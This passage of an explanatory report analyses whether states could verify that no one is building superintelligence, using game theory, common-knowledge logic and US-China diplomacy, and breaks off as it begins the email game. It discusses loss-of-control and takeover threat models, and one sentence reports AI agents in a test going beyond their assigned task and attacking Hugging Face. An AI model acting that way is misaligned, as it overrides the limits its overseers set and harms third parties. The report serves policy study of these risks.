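# Common knowledge and international AI coordination: whether states could verify that no one is building superintelligence

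## The race to superintelligence and the talks on slowing it

Superintelligence, or artificial superintelligence (ASI), is an AI system that vastly exceeds humans at nearly all cognitive tasks, including designing other AI systems. No developer had announced one by December 2026. Several are trying to build one, most of them private companies in the United States. Ilya Sutskever, formerly of OpenAI, named his company Safe Superintelligence. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, is in the same race. Chinese developers are some way behind the leading American ones.

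The case for stopping rests on the possible dangers of building superintelligence too early. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research non-profit that has drafted an international agreement on superintelligence, write that many experts worry about geopolitical instability, misuse by malicious actors, and human extinction caused by a system whose goals diverge from those of its makers. In 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a campaigning non-profit, published an open letter calling for a prohibition on superintelligence. The AI Safety Newsletter reported that over 50,000 people had signed it.

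Since companies do most of the work of building superintelligence, a state that wants to hold back must both refrain from building it and prevent anyone under its jurisdiction from doing so.

### Why frontier training needs so many chips

To train a model, a developer feeds it data and adjusts its parameters, the billions or trillions of numbers that determine its output, a little at a time. Each adjustment takes a great many multiplications and additions. Training compute is the total number of these operations, abbreviated FLOP, and some arithmetic shows why a large run needs a data centre. Suppose that a model takes 10²⁶ operations to train. A laptop that performs 10¹² operations a second would need about three million years. A specialised AI chip such as Nvidia's H100 performs at most about 10¹⁵ a second, and in a long run perhaps 40 per cent of that, so the job comes to

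10²⁶ ÷ (4 × 10¹⁴) = 2.5 × 10¹¹ chip-seconds,

or roughly 8,000 years of work for one chip. Some 32,000 chips working together finish it in three months.

To work together, the chips have to exchange intermediate results throughout the run, so developers pack them close together and join them with very fast links. Each chip draws a kilowatt or more, including its share of cooling and networking, so the whole cluster draws tens of megawatts. Outsiders can look for the large buildings, the heavy power lines, and the orders placed with the few firms able to make the chips. The limit is loose, because better methods keep lowering the number of operations needed for a given ability.

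The US government already treats chips as the point of control. In November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said Nvidia's second-tier H200 was the most advanced AI chip China could buy under licence, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. Days earlier, the Commerce Department had tightened the rules again and extended them to overseas data centres where Chinese entities rent computing power. Bessent also said Chinese chipmakers were "probably many years behind", though he has an interest in defending his government's policy.

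### The argument in four premises

Some writers argue that states race towards superintelligence mainly out of fear, and that the right kind of assurance could end the race. They rely on four premises.

1. States would rather that no one built superintelligence.
2. They race because each fears that another will get there first.
3. Restraint needs common knowledge of restraint: every state must know that the others are holding back, know that the others know it, and so on without end.
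4. Verification, the means by which one party checks whether another is keeping to an agreement, could supply that knowledge.

If all four hold, and everyone can see that no one is building superintelligence, then no state has a reason to start.

The first premise is stronger than it seems, because the argument works only for states that want to hold back whenever the other side does, a situation game theorists call a trust dilemma. A government may well prefer universal restraint to a universal race, but prefer winning the race to either. Proof that its rivals had stopped would not persuade such a government to stop. Fear is also not the only motive for building superintelligence. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, believes that AI could cure most major diseases in the next five to ten years, and a government that shared his belief would have a reason to continue even if it had no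 rivals.

The third premise depends on the difference between mutual knowledge and common knowledge. Suppose that the United States and China have both stopped trying to build superintelligence, and that each knows the other has stopped. This is mutual knowledge. If China cannot tell whether the United States knows that China has stopped, it has to consider that the United States might rush to build superintelligence out of fear, and so it has reason to prepare to do the same. Under common knowledge, each country also knows that the other knows, and so on at every further level, which removes this uncertainty.

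Some critics of the argument think that no inspection could ever rule out a secret project, so states could never get the assurance. Others think that states don't need it, because they could hold back on much weaker evidence or simply out of concern for their own safety.

### Calls for a slower pace from inside the companies

On 28 July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published a short statement titled "Pacing the Frontier". The software developer Simon Willison reports 1,324 signatures, including those of Sutskever, Amodei, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. The signers asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing "automated AI development", meaning AI research increasingly carried out by AI systems themselves, because, they said, the world "lacks the technical and governance tools to deliberately pace frontier-wide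 progress" (quoted in Fortune, 2026). They did not ask anyone to slow down yet. Mowshowitz endorsed the request in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* and took it as a call to prepare mechanisms for later use.

The admission matters more to the four premises than the request does. People who build these systems believe that the world could not at present deliberately slow frontier AI development, even if everyone wanted to. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* reports that they also think no company or country can slow it alone. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compared their position to a prisoner's dilemma, in which each player does better by pressing ahead whatever the other does. If the comparison is exact, the companies would need an enforced rule, because assurance about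 their rivals would not help. But an appeal to government fits the trust dilemma just as well, since a company that would gladly slow down alongside its competitors still needs someone to check that they have.

By then, the US government had shown that it could hold companies back, at least for a while. Anthropic suspended its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models for several weeks to comply with export controls, Fortune reported, and OpenAI delayed the full rollout of GPT-5.6 after officials judged that it had similar capabilities. Both cases concerned access to finished models, which is far easier for a government to observe than training.

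In September, Amodei (2026) went further than the July statement, arguing in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that developers must slow the pace at which they improve their models. His reasons were that AI systems were increasingly helping to build their successors and that, in an OpenAI test that summer, AI agents had gone beyond their assigned task and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models. He thought that spending even an extra year or two on making models safe could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* describes his plan. First, each company would give outside evaluators lasting, employee-like access so that they could check whether it follows its stated practices. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked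 progress. Finally, the United States and other democracies would try to coordinate with authoritarian governments, including China's.

Amodei attached a condition to this last step, that no slowdown may let China overtake the United States and its allies. He also backed restrictions on selling China advanced chips and the equipment to make them. In a policy paper on AI leadership in 2028, Anthropic had argued that tighter chip controls, together with measures against distillation (training one model on the outputs of another), might lock in a lead of 12 to 24 months. The company said this lead would help in engaging Chinese experts on safety. But Beijing may see an offer to slow down only while the United States stays a year or two ahead as a reason to speed up.

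The reaction in China's state press supports this. The *Global Times* described the essay as an attempt "to curb China's AI development through technological barriers and regulatory monopolies", as quoted by the commentator Alberto Romero in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. The heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind supported Amodei, but Romero writes that President Donald Trump rejected the slowdown. In November, Amodei published a second essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), which set out principles for AI legislation.

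### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

As far as public reporting up to early December 2026 shows, the United States and China have no agreement that limits AI development. The two governments have agreed to discuss risks and to set up a channel for telling each other about incidents.

American and Chinese officials discussed AI risks in May 2024, and later that year the two governments agreed on the importance of human control over nuclear weapons. They then held no formal talks on AI for two years, according to the newsletter *AI Safety in China*. When Trump visited Beijing in May 2026, he and President Xi Jinping agreed to open an intergovernmental dialogue on AI.

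Xi's visit to Washington in September led to almost identical announcements from the two governments, quoted in ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). They announced a dialogue "to exchange views on risks and benefits", with the next exchange due by or in November, and a bilateral communication channel for incidents. The White House called the dialogue the U.S.-China Super Intelligence Dialogue, while the Chinese State Council called it the China-U.S. AI Dialogue. Trump dislikes the term "artificial intelligence" and has replaced it with "super intelligence", or SI, so his administration uses the phrase for AI of every kind, including present-day chatbots. The White House said that Xi had accepted the new term, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). Beijing said only that it respected the American wording, as quoted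 in Mint's *US-China AI hotline*. The American name is therefore no sign that the two governments have discussed whether anyone should build ASI.

The incident channel presupposes continued AI development. Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, told VOA, the US international broadcaster, that a likely trigger for a notification would be an autonomous AI agent breaking into websites or other online resources in either country. Each government would first have to require its own companies to report serious incidents, and the two would then have to agree on how serious an incident must be before one notifies the other. Such a channel would be used to report accidents, but it would not show either government what the other country's companies are training. Chris McGuire, a former official of the US National Security Council, thought it could still build some confidence, but he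 suspected that September's modest results were already close to the most the relationship would allow. He said China is still close enough behind the United States to believe it can catch up.

Expectations for November were therefore low. According to VOA's *Trump–Xi talks to test progress on trade, SI and strategic stability* (2026), Bessent said on 10 November that he wanted exchanges on how to evaluate advanced models before release, on preserving human control, and on a direct line for serious incidents. He did not say whether the line announced in September was working yet.

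Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, on the sidelines of the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation summit. Bessent reported only one specific result on AI. He said the next day that the two leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, and that neither side should launch a major military operation without a person taking part. He added that this had "nothing to do with competition" between the two countries over AI. Neither government has explained how the understanding will work, as Udinmwen (2026) pointed out in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*. Xi called for closer coordination to keep AI under human control, according to The Straits Times' *China's Xi says US should do 'right thing' on Taiwan* (2026).

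The financial news site BigGo Finance made a broader claim in *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026), reporting that the leaders had agreed to establish "minimum guardrails" for AI safety. The phrase does not appear in Reuters' report of Bessent's remarks, and without a published text it is hard to know what the agreement would commit anyone to. It is also unclear whether officials held the formal round of the dialogue that both governments had promised for November.

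Trump, meanwhile, has shown no wish to slow down. At a press conference on 20 November he said that the two countries could work together on safeguards, but also that "Whoever wins SI wins", according to Global Times' *Trump speaks highly of China visit, signaling continued positive momentum in ties* (2026). By SI Trump means AI in general, and a president can want to win at AI without wanting anyone to build a system that vastly exceeds humans at nearly everything. The remark is therefore weaker evidence against the first premise than it sounds, even though it describes a prize rather than a danger. Cui Fan, a Chinese trade economist quoted in the same article, saw the American position as an attempt to manage the risks jointly while keeping the technological advantage.

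The two leaders expected to meet for a fourth time in December, at the Group of 20 summit in Miami. Their armed forces were still working on a memorandum to prevent accidents between them, and disagreements within the US administration had slowed the work, according to The Korea Times' *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says* (2026).

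## When fear of a rival's project drives a race

Assurance that a rival isn't building superintelligence can stop a government only if it is racing out of fear. Such a government is hard to tell apart from one that is racing to win, because both buy chips, recruit researchers and point to their rival's progress.

Fear can drive an arms race even between states that mean each other no harm. Jervis (1978), in *Cooperation under the security dilemma*, explained that what one state does to protect itself tends to make others less secure, and they respond in kind. He argued that the dilemma is milder when defence has the advantage over attack and when defensive forces look different from offensive ones. Superintelligence may meet neither condition. Attack would have the advantage if the first state to build it could disarm all the others, and a data centre looks the same whether its owner wants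 protection or dominance.

### Two games that produce the same race

Suppose that two states each choose, without seeing the other's choice, whether to hold back or to race. Each state attaches a value, or payoff, to the four possible outcomes:

| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| **State holds back** | a | c |
| **State races** | b | d |

In a prisoner's dilemma, the payoff is highest for racing alone (b), followed by both holding back (a), both racing (d) and holding back alone (c). Suppose these payoffs are 10, 8, 2 and 0. Racing then brings a state 10 instead of 8 if its rival holds back, and 2 instead of 0 if its rival races. Each state therefore races whatever it expects the other to do, and both end up with 2 when they could have had 8. Even perfect assurance that the rival has stopped makes no difference, because racing still brings 10 instead of 8.

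In a trust dilemma, a state still prefers a joint race to holding back alone (d > c), but it prefers joint restraint to both a joint race (a > d) and racing alone (a > b). Joint racing and joint restraint are now both stable, because neither state gains by changing course alone. A state that is certain its rival will hold back does best by holding back too, so assurance can end this race.

Ending a prisoner's dilemma also requires a penalty. If inspectors would catch a lone racer with probability q, and other states would then impose a penalty k, racing alone is worth b − qk on average, and restraint is the better choice once qk exceeds b − a. With the payoffs above and a penalty of 10, inspectors would have to catch more than one cheat in five. Shlomit Wagman, a former head of Israel's anti-money-laundering authority, argues for a similar approach in *The U.S. and China will never trust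 each other on AI* (2026). Wagman accepts that perfect verification is impossible and wants cheating to be detectable enough, and its consequences severe enough, to make compliance the rational choice. But a state that expects superintelligence to put it beyond anyone's reach has little to fear from later punishment, so the penalty would have to come while the project was still under way.

### The Manhattan Trap

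Some advocates of racing think no agreement could hold. Leopold Aschenbrenner, formerly of OpenAI, wrote in 2024 that arms control around superintelligence would be "extremely unstable", because the first state to break out of an agreement might gain a permanent lead. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma*, a post on the forum LessWrong, quotes the passage to dispute it.

Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue in *The Manhattan Trap* that the case for an American crash programme depends on two assumptions that also give reasons against it. The first is that superintelligence would give the first state to build it a decisive military advantage, enough to overcome even a nuclear deterrent. The second is that states are rational, aware of this prospect, and concerned above all with their own survival. Katzke and Futerman don't defend either assumption, but they argue that anyone who accepts both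 should see three dangers in racing.

One danger is war. A nuclear-armed rival that saw the project coming would have reason to attack the data centres and chip factories before the project was finished, perhaps with cyberattacks or conventional weapons in the hope of keeping the war limited. An American project could avoid this danger if the rival did not understand the stakes, but then the United States would have no race to win. The United States could try to hide its progress, though this seems unlikely to work for such a large project. The rival might also hold off because it thought it could win, in which case the race would be too close to leave time for safety. Espionage adds to these risks, since a rival will keep pace if it can steal the results and has more reason to attack if it cannot.

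Another danger is losing control of the system. The system can give a decisive military advantage only if its abilities improve very fast, because rivals could match gradual progress. Methods that control a weaker system may fail after such rapid improvement, and a race leaves little time to find new ones.

The last is a concentration of power at home. Whoever commands a system stronger than foreign armies is also stronger than their own country's courts, legislature and army. An American victory could therefore end the democracy that the people who sought that victory wanted to protect.

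Katzke and Futerman conclude that the race is a trust dilemma. The dangers make a joint race look worse than joint restraint, but a trust dilemma also requires that joint restraint be better than racing alone, which is harder to show. A state racing alone still risks being attacked, but it faces a smaller risk of losing control because it has no close competitor and can take its time. A president or party leadership that expected to hold the resulting power might not see its concentration as a drawback. Katzke and Futerman also assume that states seek security rather than dominance, which excludes the kind of government most likely to prefer winning.

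### How confident a state must be

A state rarely knows for certain what its rival is doing, so it has to bet. Let p be the probability it gives to the rival's holding back. On average, holding back is then worth pa + (1 − p)c, and racing is worth pb + (1 − p)d. Restraint pays if

p(a − b) > (1 − p)(d − c),

which rearranges to

p > (d − c) / ((a − b) + (d − c)).

A state loses a − b by racing when its rival holds back, and d − c by holding back when its rival races. In a prisoner's dilemma, a − b is negative, so no value of p is high enough to make holding back the better choice.

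In Katzke and Futerman's illustration, each state gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, the payoffs are 2 and 0. For the game to be a trust dilemma, the 2 must go to the racer, since otherwise holding back would be the better choice even against a racing rival and neither state would need assurance. So a = 10, b = 2, c = 0 and d = 1, and the threshold is 1/(8 + 1), or 1/9. A state with these payoffs should hold back even if it thinks there is an 85 per cent chance that its rival is racing.

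Now suppose that racing alone is nearly as good as joint restraint and that falling behind is a disaster, so that a = 10, b = 9, c = −10 and d = 0. This is still a trust dilemma, but the threshold becomes 10/(1 + 10), or 10/11. The state needs to be about 91 per cent sure that its rival will hold back before it does the same. Assurance is useful with either set of payoffs, but the weakest inspections might be enough for a state with the first set, while very good ones might not satisfy a state with the second.

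The formula is consistent with Jervis, who found cooperation more likely when being exploited does little harm, exploiting others gains little, joint cooperation brings large gains, joint conflict does great harm, and each side expects the other to cooperate. It fits less well with Katzke and Futerman's claim that the required confidence falls as the gap between joint restraint and a joint race widens. Their claim is true if b and c stay fixed, but the threshold is eight times as high in the harsher example as in their own illustration, even though the gap is wider (10 rather than 9). AI Frontiers' *Why Racing to Artificial Superintelligence Would Undermine America’s National Security* (2025), a shorter version of their argument, likewise argues that states will tolerate more imperfect verification the worse a race would be. But if superintelligence brings a decisive military advantage, being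 the only one to hold back is also far worse, which raises the threshold.

Another example in *The Manhattan Trap* supports the same conclusion. The United States is close to building superintelligence and thinks it has a 10 per cent chance of losing control of it. It also thinks that if it holds back, there is a 20 per cent chance that China will build one, and it regards Chinese dominance as no better than extinction. A government that cares only about its own survival will build, because a 10 per cent risk of disaster is smaller than a 20 per cent risk. If disaster counts as −1 and survival as 0 in the formula, then a = 0, c = −1, and b and d are both −0.1, so the threshold is 0.9/(0.1 + 0.9), or 90 per cent. The United States is only 80 per cent confident that China would hold back too. Verification that halved its doubt to 10 per cent would only make it indifferent between building and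 holding back.

Since the rival faces the same calculation, each state must also consider how confident the other is.

### What turns one game into the other

The commentator Hunter Ash argues that deterrence cannot work for superintelligence as it does for nuclear weapons. A state can build a bomb and keep it unused so that it can retaliate if attacked. Ash thinks that building a superintelligence is the same act as using it, so a state that held back from building one would have no way to retaliate. He concludes that restraint makes sense only if the chance of catastrophe is well above 50 per cent.

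*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma* shows that the level of risk at which racing alone stops being attractive depends on how bad a catastrophe would be. In the model, nothing happens if nobody builds. A state that builds alone wins if it keeps control of its system, and everyone suffers a catastrophe if it doesn't. If the catastrophe is as bad as winning is good, the threshold is a 50 per cent risk, as Ash supposed. If it is nine times as bad, the threshold is 10 per cent, and if it is 99 times as bad, 1 per cent. Above the threshold, the game is a trust dilemma. The post adds that Amodei and Elon Musk, who runs xAI, have both put the risk at 10 per cent or more.

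That result shows only that an agreement could be stable once both sides are sure of each other. Combining the same model with the confidence formula gives a less comfortable picture. Suppose that losing the race is as bad as winning is good, that catastrophe is nine times as bad, and that each side has an even chance if both race:

| Risk of losing control | Confidence needed in the rival's restraint |
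|---|---|
| 5% | No level is enough |
| 11% | 90% |
| 15% | 63% |
| 20% | 44% |
| 30% | 26% |

Just above the crossover, a state still needs to be nearly certain that its rival will hold back. Fear of losing raises the required confidence further. With a 20 per cent risk, making defeat five times as bad as victory is good raises it from 44 to 71 per cent. The game remains a trust dilemma throughout, as the post points out, but weak verification could no longer resolve it.

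*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), from the think tank RAND, finds a similar dividing line for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can substitute for people in most or all economically and militarily relevant tasks. In its model, one of two countries is certain to build AGI, and each decides whether to sacrifice safety for speed. Speeding up improves a country's chance of being first but creates an expected loss for both. Suppose that being first is worth 100 and being second 20, and that a country which speeds up alone raises its chance of being first from 50 to 70 per cent. Those 20 percentage points are worth 16 to it, a fifth of the difference between 100 and 20. If the shared loss is below 16, the countries are in a prisoner's dilemma. If it is above 16, going slowly together is stable, but so is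 racing together.

Abraham and colleagues also let the countries choose again in each round until AGI arrives. Repetition can sustain restraint even in a prisoner's dilemma, because each side can punish cheating by accelerating in later rounds. Each side must be able to detect cheating to do this, so monitoring is useful even where assurance alone would fail. The threat of punishment weakens as AGI comes closer, because there are no more rounds after it arrives. In *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, another RAND study, Root (2026) finds that adding catastrophic risks that accumulate over time to the model could create conditions for cooperation.

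The RAND team's model starts both countries level, but in reality the United States is ahead of China. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) allows for a lead. Each state either races, accepting a 15 per cent risk of catastrophe if it wins, or pauses, which removes the risk but slows it down. The paper's formulas give thresholds for two level states in a winner-takes-all contest, when both have a fairly clear idea of what building superintelligence requires. Both race if losing control is less than about 1.6 times as bad as winning safely is good. Between 1.6 and 8.9 times, they are in a trust dilemma. Above 8.9 times, each would pause even if the other raced.

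If one state has enough of a lead to win 88 per cent of the time when both follow the same policy, the state behind will pause alongside the leader only if losing control is at least 3.6 times as bad as winning is good, because a cautious leader gives it a rare chance to overtake. Between about 1.4 and 3.6 times, the leader pauses and the laggard races, which Roussel and colleagues call Subversion. Proof that the leader had paused would not help, since the pause is what gives the laggard its chance to overtake. Amodei's proposal to slow down while keeping China behind would preserve such a lead, which in this model makes it harder to persuade China to hold back.

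The preprint has not been peer reviewed, and two of its seven authors are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a prohibition. The pause it models is temporary, and one side still builds superintelligence in the end, though more safely. The model therefore supports delaying superintelligence better than it supports never building it.

### Leaders who doubt the danger or trust their own controls

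All these models use the risk as leaders perceive it. A government that puts it at 5 per cent would want to build alone unless it thought catastrophe more than 19 times as bad as winning is good. *Wouldn't some nations reject a ban?*, from the online companion to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, supports a ban but grants that a reckless state might go ahead if it saw a 95 per cent chance of great wealth and power and a 5 per cent chance of killing everyone. It argues that these are not the real odds, because nobody is close to being able to control a superintelligence, and that leaders who understood the evidence would see building one as suicide. It adds that even North Korea has not used its nuclear weapons.

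If a leader remained unconvinced, the companion paper proposes that the other powers threaten to stop the project, by force if necessary. That may work, but it would do so by changing the leader's payoffs, as in a prisoner's dilemma, rather than by assurance. The coalition would also need inspectors to tell it when to act.

Some governments might not want a joint pause. In each round of the game in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), two players who both choose the unsafe option earn 2 each, while two who play safe earn only 1. Both sides would rather race together than hold back together, an ordering game theorists call Deadlock. But the danger builds up over the whole game, and once the chance of final disaster passes about 13 per cent, two safe players do better than two unsafe ones. The premise that states would rather no one built superintelligence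 is false for leaders who believe the danger is smaller than that.

Confidence in one's own engineers has the same effect as doubting the danger. A state may accept that superintelligence would be deadly in a rival's hands and still believe that it can control what it builds itself. It would then want to race alone, and the prisoner's dilemma returns. *The Manhattan Trap* replies that a system able to bring decisive military advantage would probably improve too fast for anyone to be confident of controlling it. That is a good reason for caution, but it may not persuade a government that trusts its own laboratories. One such government is enough to undermine an agreement, since a fearful rival that recognises its confidence has reason to race as well. Progress in safety research could even weaken an agreement by lowering the perceived risk until states no longer want to keep it.

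The assumption of decisive military advantage is also open to doubt. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, the political scientist James Fearon argues that AGI is unlikely to let any state disarm a well-prepared nuclear power. An attacker could not test such a strike beforehand, and the defender could use decoys, random movements and computers cut off from any network. If he is right, losing the race is less dangerous, and a state risks less by holding back alone. But a rival would also have less reason to attack a lone racer, which makes racing alone more attractive. Karl Mueller adds in the same volume that governments act on what they believe, so a state could start a war over a first strike that was never technically possible.

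Sarah Kreps thinks the main danger is a long period of uncertainty before AGI arrives, when states are likely to misjudge one another. She thinks a faster and more open race might be more stable. On her view, an agreement to hold back could prolong the danger unless verification removed much of the uncertainty.

### Profit, prestige and longer lives

Companies have reasons to race that inspecting a foreign country would not remove. Abraham and colleagues cite an estimate that AI could be worth as much as $17.1 trillion to $25.6 trillion a year worldwide, and report that Google's co-founder Sergey Brin pushed the company's AI team to work 60-hour weeks to win the race to AGI. Roussel and colleagues report that Eddie Wu, chief executive of the Chinese company Alibaba, has announced a roadmap to superintelligence with more than $53 billion of investment. In the volume by Kreps and colleagues,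 Miles Brundage argues that competition already leads companies to cut corners on safety and security. Many of these rivals are in the same country, so OpenAI would still have to worry about Anthropic even if it learned that every Chinese laboratory had stopped.

A government can end a race among its own companies by law, without waiting for them to trust one another. Profit therefore threatens restraint mainly by making governments unwilling to pass such a law. Roussel and colleagues note that an American administration also has domestic political incentives, and the next election may matter more to it than the country's long-term interest. An industry that drives investment and tax revenue can press its case in every election.

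Katzke and Futerman's partial answer is an agreement that covers only projects aimed at superintelligence and leaves most civilian AI alone. Companies could then keep selling products that already make money. This works if investors are funding companies for those products, but less well if they are funding them for the chance to own the first superintelligence.

Prestige is a harder motive to deal with, because a rival's restraint makes it easier to be first. A commenter on *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* raised another motive with the same problem. Building superintelligence quickly could save an ageing leader or executive from dying of old age and let them live almost indefinitely. The post's author answered that government officials do not take this into account, although the heads of AI companies might. The commenter replied that officials would start to do so at about the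 time they started to take extinction seriously, since both ideas follow from believing that superintelligence is possible. If so, persuading leaders of its power will also give them a reason to build it.

### What Washington and Beijing appear to want

Most of the evidence of how each government sees the payoffs is indirect. In 2024 the top recommendation of the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, was a Manhattan Project-style programme to acquire AGI. The Biden administration then issued new export controls on AI chips and models and ordered federal agencies to help build AI infrastructure faster. AI Frontiers reports that the day after Trump took office, he endorsed Stargate, a private data-centre venture whose backers had promised between $100 billion and $500 billion. The White House called its July 2025 AI action plan "Winning the Race".

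None of this amounts to a decision to build superintelligence. At the end of 2024, Katzke and Futerman judged that most American politicians wanted to keep a general technological lead over China, which a state could do without trying to build superintelligence. Abraham and colleagues see some evidence that China cares more about spreading AI through its economy than about building the most advanced models. If that is right, China gains less from racing alone, and its payoffs are closer to those of a trust dilemma.

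The United States and China have also acknowledged the danger. Both were among the 28 countries that signed the 2023 Bletchley Declaration, which raised concerns about catastrophic risks from frontier AI. Roussel and colleagues cite the declaration, and the government AI safety institutes that followed, as a sign that states increasingly fear losing control. Most of their examples of government action come from 2023 and 2024, before Trump returned to office. Xi has since spoken of the risk of losing control of AI, and in Shenzhen he called again for keeping it under human control.

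Such statements suggest that both governments see something to fear in an unrestrained race, but they do not show whether either would prefer joint restraint to winning. Even a government that meant to race would have reason to sound cautious, because it would want its rival to hold back. Better evidence would be a real sacrifice, such as halting a project that the government believed was ahead.

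## Common knowledge, and how near to it states would have to come

A state in a trust dilemma holds back only if it is confident enough that its rival will do the same. According to the third premise, only common knowledge of restraint can give it that confidence.

Suppose again that the United States and China have both stopped and that each knows the other has, but neither is sure that the other knows about its own halt. Beijing thinks there is an 80 per cent chance that Washington knows about the Chinese halt, and expects Washington to restart if it doesn't know. Beijing can therefore be at most 80 per cent confident that American restraint will last. If holding back alone would be a disaster, as in the harsher example in the previous section, a state needs to be about 91 per cent (10/11) confident of the other's restraint to keep holding back, so Beijing restarts its project. Washington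 reasons the same way and restarts too, even though each knew that the other had stopped.

In the milder example, where a state needs only 11 per cent confidence (1/9), both would have gone on holding back.

### What Lewis and Aumann meant

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Knowledge* (2001) illustrates the step from mutual to common knowledge with students who each know that the teacher will be late. Each may think that nobody else knows, until one of them says it aloud.

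An announcement can change what people do even if it tells them only what they already knew. In an old puzzle, two people at a barbecue have sauce on their faces. Each can see the other's face but not their own, so both know that someone is messy. The cook announces that at least one person is messy, and says he will keep ringing a bell until everyone with sauce on their face has wiped it off. Neither moves at the first ring, because each can see that the other is messy. Each then realises that the other would have wiped their face at the first ring if they had seen a clean one, so both wipe their faces at the second. In the same way, a joint statement about a halt might tell two intelligence services nothing new and still change what their governments do.

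The philosopher David Lewis gave the first full account of common knowledge in *Convention* (1969). He started from a public event, such as an announcement. Everyone must have reason to believe that the event happened, and the event must give them reason to believe that the others have that reason too. It must also give them reason to believe the fact in question. People must share enough background and standards of reasoning to expect one another to draw the same conclusion. The endless chain follows from these conditions, so nobody has to think through it step by step. Lewis later regretted the word "knowledge", because people can meet all his conditions and still be wrong, as they could be if a state convincingly staged a halt.

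The economist Robert Aumann gave a mathematical definition in 1976, based on which situations each party can tell apart. Take four situations that might follow from a Chinese decision about whether to stop:

| Situation | What has happened | Who cannot tell it from the next |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | China is still building | United States |
| 2 | China has stopped, but the United States has not found out | China |
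| 3 | The United States has found out, but China does not know this | United States |
| 4 | China has learned that the United States found out | |

In situation 4, both governments know that China has stopped, and China knows that the United States knows. But the United States thinks it may be in situation 3. In situation 3, China would think it might be in situation 2, and in situation 2 the United States would think it might be in situation 1, where China is still building. On Aumann's definition, a fact is common knowledge only if it holds in every situation such a chain can reach. The Chinese halt doesn't hold in situation 1, so it is not common knowledge. If both governments had learned of the halt together, at an event where each saw the other present, situations 2 and 3 could not have arisen.

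Common knowledge also differs from private certainty and from trust. A government with an excellent spy may be certain that its rival has stopped, but the rival doesn't know this and may still fear an attack or a renewed race. Common knowledge doesn't require trust, which means relying on someone without being able to check. Two enemies who watch the same factory being demolished have common knowledge that it is gone. Wagman may be right that the United States and China will never trust each other on AI, but they could still gain common knowledge that a particular data centre was idle.

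### Knowing the danger and knowing what rivals are doing

Some writers who hope that common knowledge will stop the AI race mean common knowledge that superintelligence is dangerous. They point out that drivers stop at red lights largely because everyone knows the rule and expects others to follow it, and suggest that a shared understanding of the danger might likewise keep developers from building a system no one can control. The four-premise argument depends instead on common knowledge that no one is building superintelligence.

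If the danger is so great that a state should hold back even while its rival races, common knowledge of the danger is enough for both to hold back without inspections. If the danger is more moderate, the states face a trust dilemma, in which each should hold back only if the other does, so each still has to find out what the other is doing.

Each government also has to know that the other takes the danger seriously. An American president who feared superintelligence, but thought that Chinese leaders did not, would expect them to race and might race first. In one respect, common knowledge of the danger is harder to create than common knowledge of restraint, because inspectors can check whether a state is building superintelligence, but informed people disagree about forecasts of the danger.

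The July 2026 statement by employees of AI companies illustrates the difference. Each signer could see more than 1,300 other names, so it became common knowledge among them that many colleagues wanted tools for slowing AI development. But the statement did not show them what any company was training.

### The two generals

Governments cannot create common knowledge by telling each other that they have stopped, if any message might get lost. Morris and Shin (1996), in *Approximate Common Knowledge and Co-ordination*, explain this with the coordinated attack problem from computer science, also called the two generals' problem.

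Two divisions of an army are camped on hills on either side of an enemy. If the enemy is unprepared and both divisions attack at dawn, they win, but a division that attacks alone loses. One general learns that the enemy is unprepared and sends a messenger to tell the other, but the enemy may capture the messenger. The second general therefore sends back a confirmation, which may also fail to arrive, so the first general confirms the confirmation, and so on.

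No number of messages can guarantee that the generals attack together or not at all. Suppose some number were enough. The general who sent the last message cannot tell whether it arrived, so he would have to attack either way. The other general would then have to attack even if it never arrived, or he might leave the sender to fight alone. The last message was therefore unnecessary, and the same reasoning applies to each message before it, until none are left and the second general has to attack without any news of the enemy.

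No real general would ask for a perfect guarantee. Morris and Shin show that one message is enough for nearly perfect coordination if both generals follow orders. The first attacks whenever he knows that the enemy is unprepared, and the second attacks if he has heard from the first. If the enemy captures one messenger in a hundred, the generals attack together in 99 per cent of the cases where the enemy is unprepared. Governments are harder to coordinate because each decides for itself, after seeing which messages have arrived.

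### The email game

*The Electronic Mail Game* (Rubinstein 1989) shows how much this matters. Its players exchange automatic messages about which of two games they are in. A version about superintelligence could run as follows.

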